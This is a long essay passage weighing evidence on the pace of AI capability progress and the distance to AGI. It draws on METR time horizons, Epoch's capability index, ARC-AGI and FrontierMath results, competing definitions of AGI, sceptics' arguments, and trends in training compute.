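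It is less clear that reasoning models caused the whole change. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024. One of Epoch's lines has only ten record-setting models and the other thirteen, too few to date the break to the month. Still, the April date is a reason to think that ordinary competition to catch up with GPT-4 caused some of the acceleration.

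Since then the pace has been steady. The frontier rose by 12.4 points in the year after o1, and by another 7.4 in the six months to June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The later rate is slightly higher, but each score has an error of around 3 points, so the difference is not good evidence of a second acceleration.

By November 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 by about two months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that scores rose over that time from 56.3% to 69.9% on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming jobs, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. These are launch figures, which tend to show a new model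 at its best. The robot result is more surprising, because Anthropic says the model had no explicit training on some of the robot tasks it can now do.

### How fast the time horizon has doubled

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports three doubling times for the 50% horizon that differ only in the start date of the fit.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
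|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | ×13 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | ×48 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | ×295 |

The flat year explains part of these large differences. A fit that starts in 2024 begins near the end of the plateau, so it mostly captures the climb, while a fit that starts in 2023 includes both. The 89-day figure is the better choice if 2024 brought a lasting change of method. If AI instead advances in bursts with pauses between them, the 131-day figure is better, because another pause will come at some point.

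In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis, cutting the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This changes the trend only slightly, because a 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling and the series from 2024 contains more than seven. If the older models' horizons stayed the same, the doubling time would lengthen from 89 days to about 93.

The choice of tasks matters much more. On METR's original collection, GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes and GPT-5's was 137 minutes, about 27 times as long. METR then added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. On this expanded collection, the same two models had horizons of 3.5 minutes and 214 minutes, a 61-fold difference.

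Estimates from the original collection give correspondingly longer doubling times. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Both collections show a speed-up, so it is probably real, but its size is much less certain than a figure like "89 days" suggests.

### GPT-3 to GPT-4, and GPT-4 to GPT-5

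Many people judge progress by OpenAI's numbered models, and Epoch AI compared the last two full steps. Using METR's original tasks, it put the gain in time horizon, the only measure that covers both steps, at 36 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the pace was slightly faster. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3 with a 36-fold gain, or one doubling every 6.6 months. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 with a 25-fold gain, or one doubling every 6.2 months.

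The rest of the comparison uses different tests for each step, because newer models were scoring close to the maximum on the older ones. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a broad quiz of academic knowledge, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. So for GPT-5, Epoch used harder tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; the hardest problems in the MATH collection; and problems in the style of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

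Epoch acknowledged the weaknesses of its exercise, which it called naive and subjective. It chose benchmarks that people cited widely at the time and that the earlier model struggled with. That is a reasonable way to capture what impressed people, but it also guaranteed room for a large gain, so "dramatic improvements" in both steps were almost certain. However, the exercise understated the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because Epoch had no results for the original GPT-4 on the three harder tests and used later versions instead. One of those, GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, was a substantial update.

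### Why GPT-5 disappointed

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and much of the press took it as a sign that progress was stalling. The Financial Times asked, "Is AI hitting a wall?" and New Scientist ran a headline about the model's modest gains. That month, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, attributed this impression to the choice of comparison. In March 2023, people had compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which was about a year behind the state of the art when ChatGPT launched. In August 2025, they compared GPT-5 with o3 and with rival models that were only months old.

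The index shows how much depends on this choice.

| Comparison | Time between releases | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with o3 | 4 months | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 with GPT-4o | 15 months | 21.2 |
| GPT-5 with GPT-4 | 29 months | 23.8 |
| GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 | 4 months after ChatGPT | 13.2 |

The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was much larger than the one that amazed ChatGPT users in 2023. But it came in many small steps over more than two years, so users didn't experience it as a single jump.

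Obsolete also asked the New Scientist writer which benchmarks he had in mind, and he named MMLU and HumanEval. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The gain shrank from 67 percentage points to 26, but a model that already solves 67% can gain at most 33. Measured in odds, GPT-5's improvement was a factor of seven, about the same as GPT-4's celebrated rise on MMLU from 44% to 86%. Tests with more room for improvement showed the progress more clearly. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

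The critics had a better case than this suggests, because some people who followed AI most closely were also underwhelmed. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the model an incremental step. On independent tests, it scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, level with Google's and xAI's models on science questions, and no better than xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Mathematician Daniel Litt saw no noticeable improvement in mathematical work. Free users, about 98% of the total, got a better model than before, but apparently without the extended thinking that produces the best results. Most people therefore could not see the 21-point gain over GPT-4o for themselves.

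Yet Wildeford thought only people with unrealistic expectations should be disappointed. He had predicted from past trends that METR would measure a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, and the result of 2 hours 17 minutes was well within his margin of error. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly called the model a solid step on the trend line and "nothing like a step change". He thought progress had felt slow for a while because companies release models so often that each one adds little.

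Eleven models set a new record on the index between o1 (December 2024) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), an average of one every seven weeks. Each improvement was modest, with an average of 1.8 points and a maximum of 3.2, but together they came to almost 20 points, one and a half times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Wildeford also suggested that OpenAI gave the name GPT-5 to the wrong model, and that o1 deserved it most. The numbers support this too. The frontier rose by 12.7 points from the day before o1-mini came out to the release of the full o1 three months later, almost as much as it had with GPT-4. The leap that people were waiting for in August 2025 had largely happened the previous autumn with o1, which had an obscure name and was better mainly at mathematics, science and programming.

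At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought it quite possible that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring 8-hour time horizons by the summer. Instead, he saw progress that was "probably somewhat faster than the historical rate", by about 50% on METR's measure. He noted that there had been no very large jumps, even though companies had by then completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He suspected that the speed-up might be a one-time gain from o3, after which the old rate had resumed, and he roughly halved his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research within three years.

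Greenblatt, Wildeford and Lambert all counted GPT-5 as evidence against very fast progress, but none took it as evidence of a stall. Wildeford argued that if reinforcement learning could scale up very quickly, GPT-5 should have been a big jump in capability, and it wasn't. This is a strong argument against the early-2025 forecasts that predicted the fastest progress, but it doesn't support the view that progress over two years was small.

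The idea of a one-time bump fits later results less well. The longest measured horizon rose from GPT-5's 214 minutes to at least 16 hours about eight months later. It doubled more than twice, taking under four months per doubling on average. METR's longest tasks are barely adequate for measuring horizons this long, so the exact pace is doubtful, but a return to the historical rate of one doubling every 210 days would have left the best model at about 8 hours.

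### ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Bouchard's favourite counter-evidence was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy. In April 2025, she listed a score of 0.0% for seven models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini. A commenter called the list disingenuous, pointing out that GPT-4.5 had 0.8% and o3-mini had 1.5% on the current leaderboard, and that the announcement Bouchard relied on contained only two zeros, both for models in restricted set-ups. Bouchard replied that her figures had been accurate as of that announcement and that the objection was nitpicking. Her main point held, since a model that solves 1.5% of such puzzles can't really do them, but the commenter was right that listing seven zeros made the evidence look more extensive and conclusive than it was.

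The commenter guessed that scores on the puzzles might suddenly jump to very high levels within one or two model generations. Bouchard wrote that the puzzles were a low bar, so a high score would show incremental progress towards AGI, while several more years without one would show slow progress or none.

The best model in the spring of 2025 scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Less than a year later, in February 2026, Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the odds of solving a puzzle had risen roughly eightyfold. By the test that Bouchard proposed, progress was not slow. She had also said in advance that even a score of 100% would not show that a system was an AGI, so the result did not affect her larger position.

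ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, had meanwhile built a harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* explains that ARC-AGI-1 and 2 present fixed puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to adapt as it explores an unfamiliar interactive environment. The environments are small two-dimensional games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and in September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the new model.

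OpenAI advertised a different number, 99.9%. Both figures are genuine, and the news site EconoTimes (2026) traced them to two versions of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter harness lets it use its developer's built-in memory features.

In July, OpenAI had complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were *retained reasoning*, which lets the model keep its chain of thought from one move to the next, and *compaction*, which condenses old material so that a long game fits in the model's working memory. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

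The 99.9% score is the better guide to what an available system can do, because customers have no good reason to switch off the model's memory. For measuring progress between models, the Standard harness is better because it treats every developer's model alike. On that measure, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. The difference between the two figures suggests that any low score, including those Bouchard cited, may partly reflect a poor connection between the model and the task rather than a missing ability.

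Astra's Standard run cost $26,000, which is a lot for puzzle games that people can solve. ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence, so it would not treat such a result as equal to a person's even if the scores matched.

Models have also nearly saturated the hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, which consists of research-level math problems. As recently as early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Fable 5 reached 88%. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch corrected the problem set in June 2026 and cut it to 43 problems, so a score of 98% leaves only one unsolved, too few to show whether another model is better than Astra.

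One would also expect mathematics to improve fastest, because a program can often check the answer. Epoch calculates separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee found that Astra scored 170 on mathematics, the highest so far, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. The strongest models are uneven, but among the subjects that benchmarks cover well, their weaker subjects are not far behind.

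### What is left of the claim

Bouchard's premise was true of the year after GPT-4 and is still true of almost every individual release, but it is false for two-year spans on every measure in the table. It was already false for such spans when she stated it in April 2025, although there was less evidence then and scores on the puzzles she cared about most had not yet improved.

A narrower version of the claim, about particular abilities, still holds. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from its own experience, and reported that AI struggles to do so. This ability is close to the quick learning that Bouchard considers essential. The finding is hard to reconcile with Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires a model to work out an unfamiliar game as it plays. Astra came out two months after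 the report and may simply be better at this. A small puzzle game may also demand much less learning than a complex board game, which would make the ARC-AGI-3 score less impressive than it looks.

The models also fall short in ordinary work. Hong tried six of them on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can improve a great deal and still miss a fixed standard, so this result doesn't mean that progress was small. But it shows that a rise of 30 points on the index isn't always enough to meet the standard an employer cares about.

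Criticisms of AI models have also changed. In 2025, Bouchard cited chatbots that gave an event in 2025 as the cause of one in 2024. In November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* still found areas in which the newest Claude model did much worse than people, but it reported that the failures were no longer simple errors or hallucinations and were harder to describe. This is what one would expect after two years of large gains that have not yet reached every area.

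## How far frontier models are from AGI

Models have improved a great deal, but no ECI score is defined as AGI, so a gain of 30 points doesn't show how much of the progress needed for AGI has been made. We need a specific criterion for AGI to judge how much progress remains and whether five years at the recent rate would be enough.

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how it is defined. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but adoption seems unlikely to account for the whole 69-year gap. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues add that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

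### The finish lines in use

By the loosest definitions, frontier models are already AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI was here. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester complained that Huang had not defined the term, but it also counted Astra as an early AGI. Forrester's analysts concede that Astra still needs close supervision and collaborates unreliably, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports. Neither side of the dispute over whether AGI could arrive within five years uses the term for a system with those limits.

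OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41% on one that requires a model to automate multi-step workflows. Judging by these scores, Astra doesn't seem to outperform humans at most paid work.

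*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses one of the hardest definitions of AGI to meet. An AGI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. A model that did this in 199 occupations out of 200 would fail. The AGI must also be on sale, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute measures professionals by their performance in 2025, so the standard will not rise if people get better at their jobs with AI's help.

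The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions on AGI with criteria that are easier to check. The weaker one requires a single system that passes a text-based Turing test, does well on school mathematics and a test of sentence comprehension, and quickly learns an old Atari game. The stronger one requires a longer and harder Turing test, high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and the ability to assemble a model car with robotic hands. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the stronger question may be too strict, because a system could do remote jobs or help with research without any skill in robotics, but may also be too lax, because it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific insights.

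The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define two of them:

- An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

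The *superhuman AI researcher* comes between the automated coder and AGI. It is the point at which a laboratory would rather keep only its AI researchers than only its best human ones. The automated coder is a much nearer target than AGI because it involves one occupation at one kind of company, and the company only has to get more from its AIs alone than from its engineers alone. The first two milestones matter most to people who expect AI to speed up AI research. These people can predict that both will arrive within five years without claiming that AI will soon outdo the best lawyers and negotiators.

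FutureSearch found several forecasters whose definitions of AGI overlap on a middle position, in which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. If AI's abilities stay uneven, it could reach that point many years before it can do all such labour. A forecaster who predicts AGI in five years and one who predicts it in 25 may therefore expect the same progress but define AGI differently.

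### The ten-ability score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure directly how far models are from AGI, which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It scores models on ten broad abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

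| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The projected date of AGI depends on whether one extrapolates the total score or each row separately. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. But ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, which the original GPT-4 lacked and which a developer can add only once. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, so if each row continued at its own pace, models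 would never reach AGI.

Storing long-term memories means keeping what one learns from experience, such as a colleague's name or a correction from last week. Using a model doesn't change the internal numbers set by its training, so each new session starts from the same place. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores instead of just the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes the plain average. GPT-5 would score zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root.

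The figures of 57% and 0% for GPT-5's progress toward AGI don't measure how much work is left, which depends on how hard the gaps are to close. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sorted the necessary advances into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" like the first reasoning models, and shifts as large as the one that produced today's language models. (Khoja also helped write *A Definition of AGI*.) Khoja and Hiscott thought one standard breakthrough might be enough for memory storage, and they put every other gap in the ordinary category. On a test of spatial navigation, for example, GPT-4o scored 39% and GPT-5 about 60%, still below the average person. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, so better engineering evidently helps.

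This is the best short answer to the claim that the distance is large, though it rests on judgement about how hard each problem is. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident of a score of at least 95% by 2030. That threshold is sensible because a model with no long-term memory can't score above 90%.

The ten-ability test also omits requirements that critics consider essential, so a model could score 100% and still fail at a job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, notes that the test's definition covers many subjects but does not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions or act independently. The definition also leaves open whether answering well when prompted is enough to count as AGI.

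### A five-year sum

METR's time horizon allows a more direct calculation. Suppose the threshold for AGI is a task that takes a skilled person one working year, or about 2,000 hours. In spring 2026, the best tested model had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 28 months, or 2.3 years. At 80% success, the horizon is 3.1 hours and would have to grow by a factor of 645, or about 9.3 doublings.

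| Finish line | Doublings needed | Years at 89 days each | Years at four months each | Years at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long software task, 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Year-long software task, 80% success | 9.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Year-long software task, 99% success | 14.8 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Year-long visual computer task, 80% success | 14.7 to 16.0 | 3.6 to 3.9 | 4.9 to 5.3 | 7.9 to 8.6 |

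The third row addresses concerns about reliability. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* cites Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who in 2023 identified reliability as possibly the hardest challenge for deep learning. If METR's curve passes through 50% success on 16-hour tasks and 80% on 3.1-hour tasks, it reaches 99% on tasks of about four minutes. This estimate is very rough because the curve is least trustworthy at the extremes. A 99% success rate is also an unfair standard for year-long tasks, because no human professional succeeds at 99% of them.

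The last row adds 5.3 to 6.6 doublings because METR measured much shorter horizons on visual computer tasks. If performance on visual tasks has been catching up since then, this adjustment is too large.

At four months per doubling, the first two rows take well under five years, and the other two take about five. At the long-run rate since 2019, only the first row takes comfortably less than five years. So even without any acceleration, the third premise of the sceptical argument is false for year-long software tasks at the recent rate, unless one requires near-perfect success.

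The extrapolation also assumes that the doubling time will hold for years, which depends on money, chips and electricity. It assumes that the starting point is right, though it lies at the edge of what METR can measure. Most importantly, it assumes that the trend will continue far beyond the data, since the target task length is nearly 70 times that of METR's longest task.

Year-long tasks may also differ in kind from day-long ones. If a year-long project is mostly fifty week-long projects in a row, a model that can plan and do week-long projects may find the year-long one only a little harder, and the last few doublings of the time horizon could come quickly. But a person also learns a great deal during a year's work, and a model that can't learn this way might stall at a horizon of a few weeks. The trend so far is compatible with either outcome.

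Even the choice of one year is a judgement call. Kokotajlo used to think that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year in early 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at the recent rate.

A model with a year-long horizon need not be an AGI, because the horizon measures performance on software tasks with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Such a model could do a year's programming but need constant help to run a sales team. Most jobs also contain few year-long tasks. An accountant's work, for example, consists mainly of tasks that take a few hours or days. If 40-hour tasks at 80% success were enough, the horizon in software would need fewer than four more doublings, which would take little more than a year at the recent rate. For AGI in the Forecasting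 Research Institute's sense, task length may therefore matter less than whether models can handle such tasks in every other occupation.

### The very long road

In late 2024, the software engineer Steve Newman accepted that AI was improving astonishingly fast but thought AGI was not near. In Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, he compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific and wrote that people usually argue about whether the boat is fast and forget to ask how wide the ocean is.

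Newman thinks the gap is wide, because people only test AI on what it can attempt. Good test questions need little outside context and have clear right answers, and those are also the easiest questions for developers to train models on. Nobody tests whether a model can manage a room of eight-year-olds. Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every event, until somebody notices that it has never entered one with an opponent or a teammate, and can't react to either.

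A commenter replied that many of Newman's examples have little to do with intelligence. An AI can't reminisce with an old friend because it wasn't there, and it can't troubleshoot a failing team because nobody has given it access to the team's emails. This is a fair point about those two examples, but lack of access doesn't explain why a model can't write a tightly plotted novel, which was also on Newman's list.

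Newman expected the real obstacles to become visible only once models were doing astonishing things and still falling short somewhere. He has been partly right so far, since models that can solve research-level mathematics problems still fall short in ordinary work. He also thought AGI would require several more breakthroughs on the scale of o1. That looks less certain now, because benchmark scores have kept rising without an equally obvious change of method.

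If the distance to AGI is unknown, nobody, including Newman's followers, can be confident that reaching it will take more than five years. Unknown obstacles are a good reason to distrust the table above, but they don't justify putting the odds of AGI within five years below one in a thousand.

### Learning on the job

Khoja and Hiscott cite Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AGI was a decade away. In the October 2025 interview, however, a decade was his estimate for AI agents that really work, and AGI could presumably come no sooner. For programming, ten years already looks far too long, because coding agents became useful within months of the interview. For general computer use, Astra completed 73% of the tasks on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, at about 40 minutes each, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 66% at 75 minutes each. That is quick progress, but it is still a long way from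 an assistant that could work unsupervised for a week.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the key ability models lacked was learning on the job. He compared them to saxophone pupils whose teacher dismisses each one after the first mistake and writes down advice for the next, who has never touched the instrument. Patel thought no pupil could learn to play this way, however detailed the advice. A human employee, by contrast, becomes valuable over months by noticing small failures and improving.

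Developers partly solve this problem by giving the model a very long text to work from, which can include a whole code base and a record of what it did earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which strength in one ability covers for weakness in another. They argue that it is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. A real solution might be a component that keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers as it works. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that many ideas of this sort were close to existing methods.

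By late 2026, models were much better at learning within a session, as Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 run with OpenAI's memory features showed. They have not shown the same improvement in learning between sessions. Even Forrester's analysts, who think AGI has arrived, limit their claim to what Astra learns within one session.

A model without lasting memory starts each task as unfamiliar with the work as an outside contractor. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on the same tasks, which suggests roughly how much never learning on the job would matter. That gap equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings in the length of tasks models can complete, or nine to seventeen months of progress at the recent rate. If raw ability can make up for unfamiliarity, the lack of memory is a delay of about that length. Raw ability will not help with work that depends on things nobody has written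 down, such as which client hates phone calls, and there the gap will remain until models can learn on the job.

### Learning from few examples

Bouchard doesn't think lasting memory would be enough, since a system could remember every experience and still learn very little from each. Her main example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. It studied a large set of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A human professional needs at most 23 years of play, a figure that unrealistically assumes sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. Some players also suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents had learned how to beat it, while it could not learn from them.

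AlphaStar learned about 1,700 times more slowly than the human player, even if all 35 years of the player's life count as training. Counting those years allows for the other knowledge that people bring to the game and that AlphaStar lacked.

The better reply is that AlphaStar is the wrong comparison. Language models learn very slowly in training, but afterwards they can pick up a new task from instructions and a little experience, without further training. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes the sceptical case with DeepMind's MuZero, which learned 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. ARC-AGI-3 more or less tests this ability to play an unfamiliar game. According to Live Science, in the run with OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers and beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels. A year earlier,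 GPT-5 had scored zero on the part of the ten-ability test that requires working out an unstated rule from feedback.

This is the most serious evidence so far against the claim that models can't learn quickly. Bouchard has to revise the argument to account for it, but can still point to reasons for doubt. ARC Prize cautions that its games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike almost any workplace. Models were still doing badly on Epoch AI's board-game test in mid-2026, and outsiders can't tell how much Astra practiced on similar games during training.

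Bouchard's point about data also still holds. Few recordings exist of psychotherapy, because patients want privacy, or of high-stakes negotiations, which happen in private. If models need far more examples than people do, they will never have enough of these recordings to become good therapists or negotiators, but they won't need them if the kind of quick learning that ARC-AGI-3 tests carries over to such work. No published result yet shows a model learning a profession that way, and under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, one profession that models can't do is enough to delay AGI.

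### New ideas

In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models, after billions of questions, had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. She doubted that a million times more data and computing power would produce one.

Bouchard's claim that there were no examples at all no longer holds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists results from AI systems, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids; hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch; and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. Some items are only candidates, such as the claimed refutations of a well-known hypothesis about how hard certain computing problems are. But many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean,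 a language in which a computer can check every step. Bouchard's claim was doubtful even when she made it, because a Google DeepMind system had found faster methods of multiplying matrices, also on the list, earlier in 2025.

Her remaining objection is that these results are mostly in mathematics and computing, where a program can check whether an idea works, so a system can generate a huge number of ideas and keep the good ones. Economics and philosophy have no such check, and in laboratory biology checking is slow and expensive. This objection is much narrower than her original one, and it does not support her conclusion that language models are incapable of original thought.

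### Seeing and understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that language models are the wrong approach to AGI. He thinks text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, so a system needs to learn a *world model* that predicts what will happen next when objects move or people act. Similarly, Bouchard writes that no AI learns from video the way language models learn from text.

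Khoja and Hiscott report that in 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a test of whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. They expected ordinary engineering to fix this, mainly because progress in other areas tends to improve models' abilities generally, but that gives their prediction little support.

Many of the models' apparent reasoning failures on visual puzzles were failures of perception, which are easier to fix. On Raven's matrices, a visual intelligence test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got a written description instead of the picture, and with the description they beat most people. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when the puzzles were enlarged, although the logic was identical. On a set of spatial reasoning tasks where humans average 89%, GPT-5 scored 71%,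 up from GPT-4o's 44% fifteen months earlier.

The newest evidence is Claude Fable 5.2's large gain on tasks with a simulated robot, which suggests that language models can learn something useful about physical objects. But a real kitchen is much messier than a simulation, and that difference could add years to the time needed to meet the stronger Metaculus question's criteria, which include assembling a model car. For definitions of AGI limited to non-physical work, LeCun's objection matters only as far as office jobs require physical intuition, which architects need far more than tax lawyers do.

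## Whether the inputs behind the trend can keep growing

The time horizon has doubled every four months, and it will keep doubling at that rate only while the inputs behind it keep growing. The most important inputs are training compute, the efficiency of algorithms and data, reinforcement learning, inference compute, and agent software. Training compute is the best measured, and its growth will probably slow within five years.

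### Training compute

Developers have raised the training compute of frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from better chips, since a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year.

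Spending can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. If the largest training run of 2026 cost $1 billion (a round number for illustration), the equivalent run at that growth rate would cost $12 billion in 2028, $150 billion in 2030 and $525 billion in 2031. Several companies could afford $12 billion, but nobody would spend $525 billion on one model unless AI was earning far more than it does now.

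Lenders were becoming choosier in 2026. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion during the year. Over three months, the extra interest lenders charge for risk rose by 5.6 percentage points for the data-centre company CoreWeave and by 1.8 points for Oracle. OpenAI was on course to burn up to $45 billion in cash that year, on revenue of about $35 billion. But investors still had plenty of money for AI. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest stock market launch on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Such sums could pay for several more years of growth, but not for five at the recent rate.

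Chip production is also growing more slowly than training compute. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of the early boom to reserves the industry could use only once. For example, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year and could quickly switch to AI chips.

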